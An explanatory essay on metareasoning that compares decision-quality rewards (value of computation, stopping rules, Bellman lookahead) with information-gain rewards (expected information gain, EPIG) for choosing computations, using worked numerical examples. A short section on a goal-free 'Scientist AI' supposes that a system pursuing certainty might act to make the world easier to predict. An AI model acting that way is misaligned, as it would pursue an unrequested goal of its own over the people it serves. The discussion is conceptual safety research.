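# Decision-quality and information-gain rewards for choosing computations

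## Choosing what to compute: the background

Metareasoning is reasoning about which reasoning to do. A reasoner needs it whenever it has more possible computations than time to run them. A chess program cannot examine every line of play before its clock runs out, and a hospital's diagnostic program cannot finish every inference while a patient waits. Such programs need a rule for choosing the next computation, based on a measure of each computation's value.

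There are two main families of measure. One scores a computation by how much it improves a later decision. The other scores it by how much it reduces uncertainty about some variable, or how much closer it brings a belief to the truth. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. She has time for only a few slow simulations, each of which gives a noisy estimate of the damage to one city. To improve her evacuation decision, she should simulate the cities where a result could change it. If her aim were to reduce uncertainty instead, she would simulate the cities whose fate is least clear, which may include one she would evacuate whatever the simulation showed.

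Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the decision-based measure to 1968, when Matheson adapted Howard's theory of the value of information and I. J. Good independently proposed the measure for controlling search in chess.

### Computations and beliefs

A computation here is an internal step, such as running a simulation, expanding one node in a search tree, or following a line of reasoning. It changes the reasoner's beliefs and uses resources, but does not act on the outside world. The reasoner's belief state is the set of probabilities it holds at a given point. Bayes' rule updates the beliefs it held before a computation (the prior) to the beliefs it holds afterwards (the posterior).

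Hay and colleagues consider a simple case in which a simulated action either succeeds or fails, and the reasoner initially considers every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. After s successes in n simulations, its estimate of the chance of success is (s + 1)/(n + 2). The estimate starts at 1/2, rises to 2/3 if the first simulation succeeds, and rises to 3/4 if the second does too.

The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon's entropy. An outcome with probability p carries a "surprisal" of log 1/p, and entropy is the average surprisal over all the outcomes:

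H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ 1/p(x)

Surprisal and entropy are measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. Each face of a fair coin has a surprisal of 1 bit, so the coin has an entropy of 1 bit. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, heads has a surprisal of 0.152 bits and tails 3.322 bits, so the entropy, which is their probability-weighted average, is 0.469 bits. A computation that moved a reasoner from 50/50 to 90/10 on some question would remove 0.531 bits of entropy, regardless of how much depends on the answer.

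A computation can provide information even though the result of a deterministic program follows logically from the program and its input. *Two Puzzles About Computation* (2014) discusses this difficulty and returns to the common-sense reply: "We compute to gain information we did not have." *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces the difficulty in part to an assumption in Shannon's theory that the observer has unlimited computing power. No deterministic transformation can add information for such an observer, but one can for an observer with limited computing power. For example, the output of a strong pseudorandom generator is a fixed function of a short seed, yet no observer who lacks the seed and is restricted to practical (polynomial-time) algorithms can distinguish it from true randomness.

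*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) models a reasoner in this position. In its example, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and an automated assistant must recommend whether to put her on a ventilator. The answer depends on the probability that she is in respiratory failure. Calculating that probability exactly from a large network of medical propositions may take too long, so the assistant keeps a probability distribution over the value that the exact calculation would give. The distribution narrows as the assistant keeps computing, and if it has to act before it finishes, it should use the distribution's mean.

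The Bayesian model treats the result of an unfinished computation much like an unseen coin toss, and nobody has fully justified doing so. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that probabilities calculated with bounded resources cannot be expected to obey the laws of probability, because obeying them itself takes computation. It also describes a newer model, the "logical inductor", which avoids treating the outputs of deterministic computations as random events. But the logical inductor does not yet give effective estimates of how much computation a task will need, which a rule for choosing computations requires. Work on choosing computations has mostly kept the Bayesian model as an idealisation.

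### The metalevel decision process

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and loss is utility with the sign reversed, so maximising expected utility is the same as minimising expected loss. The intensive-care case has four possible outcomes, depending on whether the patient is in respiratory failure and whether the doctors ventilate her. Needless ventilation can mean a long hospital stay and a high risk of dying from conditions such as pneumonia, while untreated respiratory failure can lead to cardiac arrest. The expected utility of each option is a straight line in the probability of respiratory failure. The two lines cross at a threshold, and the assistant should recommend the ventilator only above it. Horvitz and colleagues keep this object-level utility separate from the cost of inference, which here is mostly the harm that delay does to a patient who needs treatment.

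Hay and colleagues formalize this as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward for each move. Ordinarily, the states describe the world and the actions change it. In a *metalevel* decision process, the states are belief states, and the actions are computations plus the option to stop. Running a computation gives a reward of −c and leads to a new belief state. The reasoner's current beliefs about what the computation will return determine the probability of each possible new state. When the reasoner stops, it takes the real action that looks best on its current beliefs and receives that action's expected utility. The total reward is this expected utility minus c for each computation run.

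One of the test problems in Callaway and colleagues is small enough to solve by hand. A reasoner must predict which of two outcomes will happen, and earns +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. It starts from the even prior described above and can gather evidence before predicting, but each piece reduces its reward by λ. If it predicts immediately, it has a 50% chance of being right and an expected reward of 0. After one piece of evidence, the favoured outcome has probability 2/3, so the expected reward is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, minus λ. If λ is below 1/3, gathering some evidence is therefore better than guessing immediately. If λ is above 1/3, the reasoner should guess, because even perfect knowledge of the underlying rate would raise the expected reward only to 1/2 before deductions, too little for more evidence to make up for what it subtracts.

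*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) considers three ways to account for computation: a penalty per unit, a fixed budget that the reasoner may not exceed, and exact search, where the reasoner must continue until it can prove its answer optimal, using as little computation as possible. An information reward fits the same framework if the belief states, computations and penalties stay the same but the reward is for reducing entropy instead of improving the final decision.

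### What "reward" refers to

Solving a metalevel decision process exactly is generally as hard as solving the original problem, as Tuisov notes. One way round this is to have a system learn which computations to choose, and at that point the word "reward" becomes a source of confusion, since people use it for three different things:

- **The criterion** that defines a good computation. The payoff in the metalevel decision process is a reward in this sense. It exists on paper, whether or not any machine ever calculates it.
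- **The training signal**, a number that a learning algorithm uses to adjust a network so that some choices become more likely in similar situations.
- **The quantity that a running system maximises**, which it does by estimating that quantity for each available option and taking the option with the highest estimate.

In the method of Callaway and colleagues, the criterion, the training procedure and the running system are closely related. The criterion is decision quality minus cost. Training tries different weights in a formula for the value of a computation to find those that earn the highest average payoff. The running system then evaluates the formula for every available computation and performs the one with the highest value.

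A payoff can shape how a network chooses computations even if the network doesn't use the payoff when choosing. Suppose engineers train a network with a payoff that penalizes wrong predictions. The network maps a belief state directly to a choice of computation, with no formula in between. If the engineers then freeze the network and remove the penalty from the payoff, the network will go on choosing the same computations.

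Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes a general argument of this sort about deep reinforcement learning, the training of neural networks by reward. If a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can, the training strengthens whatever in the robot led it to do so. It does not follow that the robot will try to get the button pressed. Turner restricts the argument to one class of training methods (model-free policy gradients) and grants that reward *can* become what a system pursues. The argument is based on how the training works, not on measurements. de Font Reaulx, in slides from 2026, similarly distinguishes the simple signals that update an animal's values from the quantity its mind optimises, and observes that standard reinforcement learning assumes one reward plays both roles.

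A system trained on a criterion that refers to decisions about the world does not necessarily pursue anything in the world, and one trained on a criterion that mentions only beliefs is not necessarily indifferent to everything else.

### Computations and physical experiments

A physical experiment has the same formal structure as a computation: the reasoner uses resources, gets an observation and updates its beliefs. Much of the mathematics of experiments therefore also applies to computations. Hay and colleagues treat the choice among simulations as a case of the "selection problem" in statistics, where the evidence traditionally came from physical samples of a batch of products.

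A computation differs from a physical test in what it does to the world. If the automated assistant spends another minute on its network of medical propositions, the only effect on the patient is a minute's delay. Drawing blood to measure her oxygen could help answer the same question, but it also puts a needle in her arm. In *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, Sezener (2018) distinguishes externally directed actions, such as opening a door, from internally directed ones, such as writing to a memory location, and holds that computations have value only through the external actions they alter. This claim favors decision-quality rewards, because an information-gain reward can score a computation highly even if it never changes an action.

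Confusing simulated trials with real ones has had practical consequences. In a bandit problem, a gambler chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown odds and wins or loses real money on every pull. UCT, a well-known method for searching game trees, uses a bandit rule to choose which game to simulate next. Hay and colleagues object that a simulated defeat usually carries no greater penalty than a simulated victory. A bandit rule is therefore wrongly biased away from moves that currently look poor, and it doesn't determine when to stop simulating. Tuisov adds that a simulated game earns nothing in the real one, even though the bandit rule assigns it a reward.

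The line between computations and experiments is not entirely sharp. Computing takes time and energy that external actions could have used, and in intensive care the time matters a great deal. The metalevel decision process accounts for this through its cost term, and Tuisov's version excludes by definition any internal action that directly changes the outside world. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern doubts that there is a hard boundary between an algorithm and its environment, and gives the example of a route-planning service whose directions change the traffic it is planning around. But the service changes the traffic by publishing directions, not by searching for them.

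### The case of a scientist AI

The choice of reward matters particularly for Scientist AI, a system designed to have no goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes the system, in work led from the organisation LawZero. Its Predictor estimates how probable statements about the world are by approximating a Bayesian posterior. The exact posterior cannot be computed in practice, and some of the Predictor's uncertainty comes from too little computing, so a second component, the Explainer, proposes which further statements are worth considering. Something has to direct that effort, and whatever directs it might act as a goal. Gwern's essay raises this worry more generally, arguing that the algorithms that learn to choose actions can also choose which data to learn from and how long to compute, and that such choices are a form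 of agency. Scoring a computation by its effect on a later decision depends on someone's view of which outcomes are better. A score based on entropy or accuracy does not depend on such a view in the same way, but a system that pursued certainty for its own sake might still have reason to make the world easier to predict.

This leaves open whether a decision-quality reward, or an information or accuracy reward, gives a system preferences about the world, and which of them a scientist AI with no goals would need in order to use its limited computation well.

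## Rewards based on the quality of a later decision

The decision-quality reward grew out of work in decision analysis on how much someone should pay for a piece of information before making a choice. In 1966 Ronald Howard defined the information's value as the expected value of choosing with it minus the expected value of choosing without it. Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, credit Howard with the first mathematical treatment, though the core idea is older. Frank Ramsey sketched a version in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages later published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990), and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another in a 1931 paper.

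These authors studied evidence rather than computation. *The Economic Value of Analysis and Computation* (Matheson, 1968) extended the idea of buying information to buying analysis. Matheson's method starts with the main decision, which is a bidding problem in his example, and compares ways of studying it more closely, such as numerical analysis or Monte Carlo analysis (averaging over random trials). The value of each procedure depends on the stakes of the main decision and on a model of what the procedure would reveal. The analyst uses the most economical procedure. I. J. Good later defined "Type II rationality" as the property of agents that choose their computations optimally before they act.

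Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used the idea in a search algorithm, MGSS*, which estimates the utility of each available search step and takes the most useful one first. To reduce the computation needed for these estimates, they valued each step as if the program had to move immediately afterwards. They showed that this "single-step assumption" is untenable in general, although their program still played Othello well. In 1991 they gave the general definition of rational metareasoning, which is to run the computation with the highest value of computation (VOC) and stop when none has a positive value. The metalevel decision process of Hay and colleagues later made it possible to prove results about whole sequences of computations, including how long an optimal reasoner keeps computing.

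### The myopic value of one computation

Let b be the reasoner's current belief state and U(a | b) the expected utility of action a on those beliefs. If the reasoner acts now, it takes the action that looks best and can expect

V(b) = maxₐ U(a | b)

A computation c would lead to some new belief state b′. The reasoner doesn't know which, but it can average over the possibilities. The myopic VOC is the expected value of the best action after the computation, minus the value of the best action now:

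VOC₁(c, b) = E[V(b′)] − V(b)

Subtracting the cost of c gives the net VOC.

Suppose that action A is worth 6, and action B is worth 10 or 0 with equal chance. B is worth 5 on average, so the reasoner would currently choose A and expect 6. A simulation would reveal what B is worth. The reasoner would then switch to B if it is worth 10 and stay with A if it is worth 0, so the VOC is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 − 6 = 2.

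A less reliable simulation has a lower VOC. If it gives the right answer 80% of the time, a favourable result raises B's expected value to 8 and an unfavourable one lowers it to 2, so the VOC is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 6 − 6 = 1. At 60% reliability, a favourable result raises B's expected value only to 6, the same as A's. The simulation still provides information about B, but its VOC is 0 because no result would make switching to B worthwhile.

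A computation's value also depends on the other options. Hay and colleagues give an example with three options. The first is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, the second is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and the third has a known value. One computation reveals the first option's worth and another reveals the second's. If the third option is worth 0, learning about the second has a myopic VOC of 0, because the second remains the best choice even at 0.25, while learning about the first has a myopic VOC of 0.25. If the third option is worth 1 instead, learning about the second becomes the better computation, because its myopic VOC rises to 0.375 while the other's stays at 0.25.

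In bandit problems with independent arms and discounted rewards, a gambler can calculate a number, called the Gittins index, for each slot machine from that machine's record alone, and play optimally by always choosing the machine with the highest index. But Hay and colleagues use the three-option example to show that no such index exists in general for choosing computations.

### Why it is never negative before costs

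Good published the standard proof in 1967, and Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, restates it. Let a* be the action that looks best now. The reasoner's current estimate of a* equals the average of the estimates it might hold after the computation, with each weighted by its probability:

E[U(a* | b′)] = U(a* | b) = V(b)

This holds for any action under Bayes' rule. In the example above, B's current value of 5 is the average of 10 and 0. Whatever the computation returns, a* is still available afterwards, so the best action then is at least as good as a*:

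V(b′) ≥ U(a* | b′)

Averaging both sides over the possible results gives

E[V(b′)] ≥ E[U(a* | b′)] = V(b)

and so VOC₁ ≥ 0. The inequality is strict exactly when there is some chance of a result that makes another action better than a*.

A graph also shows this. Let p be the probability that B is worth 10. The value of the best action, V, is flat at 6 until p reaches 0.6, then rises in a straight line to 10 at p = 1. Because V is convex (it bends only upwards), a straight line joining two points on it never passes below it. The perfect simulation moves p from 0.5 to either 0 or 1. The line joining V(0) = 6 to V(1) = 10 has a height of 8 at p = 0.5, where V is 6, and the gap of 2 is the VOC. The 80% simulation moves p to 0.2 or 0.8, where V is 6 and 8, so the line joining those points has a height of 7 at p = 0.5 and the VOC is 1. Ramsey's manuscript contains a diagram of this kind, in which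 the length of a vertical segment represents the gain.

Good's theorem concerns experiments, and applying it to thinking takes further work. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended it to cases where the reasoner learns nothing for certain and only shifts its probabilities. Skyrms extended it further, to belief changes that come from pure thought, with no observation. His result requires the reasoner to regard the coming change as learning. For example, its current confidence in a statement, on the supposition that it will end up 70% confident of it, must be 70%. A reasoner that expects a bug to distort its conclusions fails this condition.

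The guarantee also applies only to the reasoner's own expectations. If a program's simulations overrate one action and the program does not account for this, its choices may be worse on average after simulating, even though it calculated a positive VOC beforehand.

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false". In one simple exception, gathering the information spoils the options. Skyrms's example is from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. In another simple exception, the reasoner is not confident that it will update correctly and then take the action that looks best. For example, someone who expects to choose the worst action after learning more has no reason to learn more.

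The theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by how good the world is likely to be given that one performs it. Skyrms illustrates this with a variation on Newcomb's problem. A fairly reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box only if she predicted that you would take that box alone, and a transparent box beside it holds $1,000. She now offers you a free look inside the opaque box. If you follow evidential decision theory, you decline, because after looking you would take both boxes whatever you saw, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty. Work on choosing computations generally uses the standard theory, in which an act's value depends on what it causes, and the theorem holds in that theory.

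### When to stop

Although VOC is never negative, a reasoner should not compute forever, because each computation has a cost. The myopic stopping rule is to run the computation with the highest VOC minus cost, and to stop and act once no computation's VOC exceeds its cost. In the first example, the reasoner should run the perfect simulation if its cost is less than 2.

Hay and colleagues prove that the myopic rule can stop computing too early but never too late. Whenever it recommends computing, an optimal reasoner would compute too, because computing once and then acting is one of the available plans and already beats acting now. A decision to stop is certain to be right only if the rule would also stop in every belief state that further computing could lead to.

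An optimal reasoner's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for one computation, because no amount of computing can provide more than perfect information. If perfect information is worth 2 and each computation carries a penalty of 0.1, the reasoner performs at most 20 computations on average.

Some problems also have an upper bound on the actual number of computations. One example is a choice between an option with a known success rate λ and one whose success rate could initially be anything from 0 to 1. Hay and colleagues show that after n simulations of the uncertain option, one more has a myopic VOC of at most λ(1 − λ)/(n + 3). This bound shrinks as n grows, so once it falls to the cost c, it never rises above c again. The optimal reasoner therefore stops after at most λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 simulations, which is 22 for λ = 1/2 and c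 = 0.01.

Other problems have no such limit. Suppose that one option succeeds half the time and the other's success rate is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3. Only the difference between the numbers of simulated successes and failures matters, so a success followed by a failure returns the reasoner to its starting point. If the penalty for each simulation is small enough, it should then continue as it did the first time. An optimal reasoner will eventually stop with probability one, but in an unlucky run its total penalty may exceed the value of the decision. It continues because earlier penalties can't be recovered and one more simulation is still worth its penalty.

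### Looking more than one step ahead

A myopic reasoner can stop too early and miss all the benefit of computing. Suppose that A is worth 7.6, and that B is worth 5 for each of two fair bits that equals 1. B is worth 5 on average, so the reasoner currently prefers A. Learning one bit would raise B's expected value to 7.5 if the bit is 1, or lower it to 2.5 if the bit is 0. Both values are below 7.6, so the reasoner would still choose A. The myopic VOC of learning either bit is therefore 0, and the reasoner stops at once. But with probability 1/4 both bits are 1 and B is worth 10, which is 2.4 more than A, so learning both bits is worth 0.25 × 2.4 = 0.6.

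Callaway and colleagues note that the myopic rule is optimal when computing has diminishing returns, meaning that each computation improves the decision by less than the one before. Returns increase in the two-bit example, and they can also increase in Callaway and colleagues' tornado problem. Because failing to evacuate a city that is then hit carries a large penalty, one reassuring simulation may not be enough to justify leaving people there, while two or more might be.

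The remedy is to value a computation by everything it makes possible, including later computations. Let V*(b) be the most that a reasoner can expect from belief state b if it computes and stops optimally from there on, after costs. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

V*(b) = max { V(b), max over c of ( E[V*(b′)] − cost(c) ) }

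The first term is the value of acting now, and the second is the value of running the best available computation and then continuing optimally. The dynamic VOC is the gain from computing over acting now:

VOC(c, b) = E[V*(b′)] − cost(c) − V(b)

The dynamic VOC formula differs from the myopic one only in the cost and in using V* instead of V inside the expectation. An optimal reasoner runs the computation with the highest dynamic VOC and stops when none is positive.

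One solves the equation by working backwards. In the two-bit example, suppose learning each bit reduces utility by c. If the first bit is 0, B can be worth at most 5, so the reasoner should stop. If it is 1, B is worth either 5 or 10, so learning the second bit has a value of 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.2, minus c. The first bit is 1 half the time, so its dynamic VOC is 0.5 × (1.2 − c) − c = 0.6 − 1.5c. The first bit is therefore worth learning if c is below 0.4. A reasoner that had to commit to learning both bits in advance could not stop after a 0, so it would get 0.6 − 2c and should learn them only if c is below 0.3.

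### Approximations

Working backwards quickly becomes impractical. With 25 options and up to ten simulations of each, every option has 66 possible tallies of successes and failures, so there are about 3 × 10⁴⁵ belief states. Practical methods therefore use something between the myopic and the dynamic VOC.

The *blinkered policy* of Hay and colleagues looks many steps ahead, but only at computations about one option at a time. For each option, it solves a separate problem, comparing that option with the best of the others while holding the others' estimates fixed. With 25 options, it solves 25 small problems instead of one much larger one. The method requires each computation to give information about only one option. When that condition holds, the blinkered estimate lies between the myopic value and the true value. The policy solves the two-bit example exactly because both bits concern B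 and A's value is known.

The blinkered policy can go wrong when a result about one option would be a reason to look at another. In the three-option example, let the third option be worth 0 and each computation reduce the reward by 0.2. Under this policy, learning about the second option has a net value of −0.2, because the second option remains the best choice whatever the result. But if the second option turns out to be worth only 0.25, learning about the first is then worth well over 0.2. The dynamic VOC includes the value of that possible follow-up, so it is slightly positive, at 0.0125.

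Sezener and Dayan study tree search, where the reasoner makes several moves in a row and can compute again between them. They illustrate the difficulty with two rooms, one with two boxes and the other with five. You choose a room and then open one box. Each box is equally likely to hold $100 or nothing. If you must pick a box blindly, either room is worth $50 on average. If you can look inside all the boxes after entering, the first room is worth $75 and the second about $97, because five boxes are less likely than two to all be empty.

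The blind figure is the room's *static value*, its value if the reasoner does no more computing before it makes its moves. The other figure is the room's *dynamic value*, its value if all remaining uncertainty disappears once the reasoner makes its first move. For any fixed plan of further computations, the expected value of a first move lies between the two. Sezener and Dayan define the VOC as the expected rise in the value of the best first move, using either kind of value.

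A common earlier formula instead compares the best move after the computation with the updated value of the old favourite, so it is positive only if the first move might change. For a single choice, the two definitions agree on average. They can differ in a tree, because a simulation may reveal a better second move after a first move that the reasoner already favours. With static values, this discovery is worth zero under the earlier formula, and Sezener and Dayan prove that a search which follows the formula may never find the best move, even with unlimited computing.

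Sezener and Dayan's dynamic value differs from the dynamic VOC of the Bellman equation because it assumes that later computing is complete and carries no penalty, and it looks ahead only to choices after the first move. In the two-bit example, B leads to no further choice, so its static and dynamic values are the same and learning one bit still scores 0. Dynamic values are also hard to calculate because they require the expected maximum of many uncertain quantities, so Sezener and Dayan use an upper bound instead. They conclude that the extra computation their methods require may be justified only when each simulation is itself computationally demanding.

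Bayesian metalevel policy search, the method of Callaway and colleagues, learns where between two extremes the true value lies. Before costs, an optimal sequence of computations should improve the decision by at least as much as its best first step alone (the myopic VOC) and by no more than perfect information would (VPI). Perfect information about everything can be a very loose upper limit when a computation concerns only one city out of many, so the method adds a third quantity, VPI_sub, the value of perfect information about only those variables that are relevant to the computation. The estimate is a weighted mixture:

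VOC ≈ w₁ · VOC₁ + w₂ · VPI + w₃ · VPI_sub − w₄ · cost

The first three weights add up to 1. The fourth is at least 1 and accounts for the cost of later computations. At the start of the two-bit example, VOC₁ is 0 and both perfect-information terms are 0.6, so putting all the weight on perfect information and setting w₄ to 1.5 gives the exact answer, 0.6 − 1.5c. But after a first bit of 1, the exact answer is 1.2 − c, and the same weights give 1.2 − 1.5c. The fit is only approximate because the same weights must be used in every belief state. In the prediction task with two outcomes, the best-fitting weights shifted entirely to the myopic term as the cost of computing rose, as one would expect if only one step is ever likely to be worth its cost.

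### What the definition requires

All these methods, like any calculation of expected information, need a model of what each computation might return. A decision-quality reward also needs three other inputs.

This kind of reward requires a set of final actions, because the value of a computation depends on which actions are available. In the first example, simulating B would be worth nothing if there were a third action worth 10 for certain, or if A were unavailable and the reasoner had to take B. The actions can be non-physical, such as the two possible predictions in the prediction task. But when a program answers questions for people whose decisions are unknown, there is no obvious set of actions to use.

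The definition also needs a utility for each action in each possible state of the world, which someone has to supply. Whether this gives the system a preference about the world is a separate question. Adding the same constant to every utility does not change the VOC. Multiplying every utility by ten leaves the ranking of actions unchanged but multiplies every VOC by ten.

That matters because the stopping rule compares the VOC with the cost of computing, so the two must be on a common scale. In the first example, a simulation that costs 3 isn't worth running for a VOC of 2, but it would be if the utilities were ten times larger and the cost stayed at 3. In intensive care, the VOC and the cost both concern the same patient's health. In a game, it is less clear how much of a win a second of computing is worth. Hay and colleagues treated the cost of a simulated game of Go as the value that an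 extra simulation would have at a later move. They doubted that anyone could calculate this value accurately, and found a workable figure by trial, one millionth where a win counts as 1. With a fixed budget and computations of equal cost, the reasoner doesn't need this exchange rate, since it only has to rank the computations and spend the budget on the best ones.

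## Rewards based on information gain or accuracy

An information reward requires a target, the variable that the reasoner is trying to learn about. Because it needs no list of final actions or utility for each one, it can score computations even for a program that answers questions for strangers.

In 1956, Dennis Lindley proposed the standard measure for comparing experiments whose only purpose is to gain knowledge. He suggested that the utility of such an experiment should be the negative entropy of the beliefs it leads to. If some experiments cost more than others, the experimenter can subtract the cost. Loredo's *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* explains why this measure appeals to physical scientists. In econometrics, decisions usually have obvious costs and benefits that an analyst can use to value data, but an astronomer who measures a planet's orbit mostly wants to report what the data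 imply, with no particular decision in view.

Bayesian experimental design grew out of this idea, and its theory already covers some computations. In *Optimal experimental design*, Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) count a detailed computer simulation as an experiment if its output helps to calibrate a simpler model.

### Expected information gain

Let θ be the target and y the result of a computation. The expected information gain (EIG) is the entropy of the reasoner's current beliefs about θ, minus the average entropy of the beliefs it might hold afterwards:

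EIG = H[p(θ)] − E( H[p(θ | y)] )

The average is over the possible results, each weighted by the probability that the reasoner currently gives it.

For example, a programmer thinks there is a 10% chance that a program contains a bug, so her entropy is 0.469 bits. An automatic checker gives a warning for every buggy program and for one in nine of the sound ones, so the chance of a warning is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. Half of that chance comes from false alarms, so a warning would raise her probability of a bug to 50% and her entropy to 1 bit. Without a warning, she would be certain that the program is sound, so her entropy would be 0. Her expected entropy after the check is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 bits, and the EIG is 0.469 − 0.2 = 0.269 bits.

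Although a warning would make the programmer less certain, she would still have learned something. Another way to measure what she learns is by how far her beliefs move. The usual measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old:

D(new ‖ old) = Σ new(θ) log₂ [ new(θ) / old(θ) ]

The divergence is zero if the beliefs stay the same and positive otherwise. A warning gives a divergence of 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.9) = 0.737 bits, and no warning gives log₂(1/0.9) = 0.152 bits. The average is 0.2 × 0.737 + 0.8 × 0.152 = 0.269 bits, which equals the average fall in entropy.

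These two averages are always equal. Splitting the logarithm in the divergence gives two terms. One is the negative entropy of the new beliefs. The other is Σ new(θ) log₂ 1/old(θ), the average surprisal of θ under the old beliefs, weighted by the new ones. Under Bayes' rule, the possible new beliefs average out to the old ones, so this second term averages out to the entropy of the old beliefs. Hence

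E( D(p(θ | y) ‖ p(θ)) ) = H[p(θ)] − E( H[p(θ | y)] )

Tsilifis, Ghanem and Hajali (2015) start from the divergence in *Efficient Bayesian experimentation using an expected information gain lower bound* and use it to decide where to measure pollutants at a contaminated site. Loredo starts from the entropy and notes that the divergence gives the same results.

The EIG is never negative, because a divergence is never negative. It is zero only if no possible result would change the reasoner's beliefs about the target.

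The EIG also equals the entropy of the result minus the average entropy it would have if θ were known. For the checker, this is 0.722 − 0.9 × 0.503 = 0.269 bits. Knowing whether the program has a bug doesn't make the output of a random number generator any easier to predict, so reading that output has an EIG of zero. If the noise is the same in every available experiment, the second term is constant, and the best experiment is the one whose result is hardest to predict. Loredo calls this strategy "maximum entropy sampling".

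Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) note in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* that the EIGs of individual steps sum to the EIG of the whole series, provided the reasoner updates all its beliefs along the way. The traditional method chooses the next step with the highest EIG. Like the myopic VOC, it can undervalue steps that are informative only in combination. For example, if the reasoner wants to know whether two fair coin flips match, seeing one flip leaves the answer at 50/50 and has an EIG of 0, but seeing both gains 1 bit. Huan and colleagues survey methods that plan several steps ahead by treating the series as a Markov decision process.

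Calculating the EIG can take a lot of computation. Usually neither the average nor the quantity being averaged has a formula, so a program has to estimate the quantity by sampling, separately for each sample in the average. Rainforth and colleagues report that for most problems, the mean squared error of the basic method falls no faster than the computation raised to the power −2/3. Making this error 100 times smaller therefore takes about 1,000 times as much computation, compared with 100 times for an ordinary average. The problem largely goes away if a computation has only a few possible results, because the program can go through them one by one. Otherwise, scoring a computation may take longer than running it.

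### The choice of target

Almost any quantity can serve as the target. Rainforth and colleagues mention the parameters of a model, the maximum of a function, the output of an algorithm and future predictions.

The choice of target can reverse the ranking of computations. In the intensive-care example, the assistant could seek information about every proposition in its medical network or only about respiratory failure. Settling twenty unrelated 50/50 propositions would gain 20 bits about the network and nothing about respiratory failure. A computation certain to move the probability of respiratory failure from 50% to either 90% or 10% would gain 0.531 bits about either target. An assistant seeking information about the whole network would therefore settle the twenty propositions first.

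The other variables still matter after the target is narrowed. A physicist may have no interest in a detector's background noise, but uncertainty about the noise makes the data harder to interpret. Loredo's method averages over such "nuisance parameters" to account for their uncertainty, but it rewards learning about them only if this helps in learning about the target.

*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) shows that the difference between two targets can be arbitrarily large. In active learning, a program chooses which examples to have labelled, and the traditional score for choosing them, BALD, is the EIG about the model's parameters. In the paper's example, someone wants to predict an unknown function at inputs between 0 and 1 and can take noisy measurements of it at any input. The model assumes that the function's values at two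 points a distance d apart have correlation exp(−d²). The person takes M measurements, at M, 2M and so on up to M².

With M = 10, the measurements are at 10, 20 and so on up to 100. They are so far apart that each gives almost independent information about the function, half a bit in this model, for a total of about 5 bits. But the nearest measurement is 9 units from the interval of interest, and the correlation at that distance is e⁻⁸¹, so the measurements give almost no information about that interval. As M increases, the information about the function goes to infinity and the information about the interval goes to zero.

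Bickford Smith and colleagues propose a score called expected predictive information gain (EPIG). Its target is the label y* of an input x* that the program draws at random from the kind of inputs it will later have to handle:

EPIG = E( H[p(y*)] − H[p(y* | y)] )

Here y is the label the program might acquire, and the average is over y and x*. They tested the two scores on a simulated problem with two classes, giving each program 50 labels and repeating the experiment 100 times. The program using BALD predicted much less accurately than one that chose at random when both chose from a pool of 100,000 unlabelled inputs. The BALD program tended to pick extreme inputs that had little to do with the test, and its accuracy fell as the pool grew and contained more of them. The program using EPIG performed well with the large pool.

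In a test with handwritten digits, the program had to distinguish 1s from 7s, but its pool contained all ten digits. EPIG had a much larger advantage over BALD here than when all ten digits mattered. EPIG still performed well when the program had no information about the test inputs and used random inputs from the pool instead. On telescope readings, satellite images and speech recordings, EPIG was clearly better in some cases and about equal in others.

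*Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the idea to the "mean marginal information gain" that David MacKay introduced in 1992. *When, Where, How* (2026) applies it to a pretrained tabular model with fixed weights. The method adds a candidate example to the model's input with each possible label in turn and measures how much the predictions change. *Causal-EPIG* (2025) addresses the same choice of target in studies of how a treatment's effect varies, where a new data point may give information about the effect's parameters or about the outcomes of other cases.

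Someone has to supply the target, just as someone has to supply the utilities for a decision-quality reward. For a question-answering system, the target could be the answer to the current question or the answers to a range of questions that people are likely to ask. The second option requires estimating which questions those are.

### Four rewards for improving beliefs

The EIG is the reasoner's forecast before a computation, but "information gain" and "accuracy" also refer to rewards calculated afterwards. In the formulas below, q denotes the probabilities a network reports before a computation, q′ those it reports afterwards, and p the exact Bayesian posterior given the same data.

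| Reward | Formula | What the calculation requires |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | H[q] − E( H[q′] ) | The network's own model of what the computation might return |
| Realised drop in entropy | H[q] − H[q′] | The two reports |
| Realised score | log₂ q′(true answer) − log₂ q(true answer) | The two reports and the true answer |
| Closeness to the exact posterior | D(p ‖ q) − D(p ‖ q′) | The two reports and the exact posterior |

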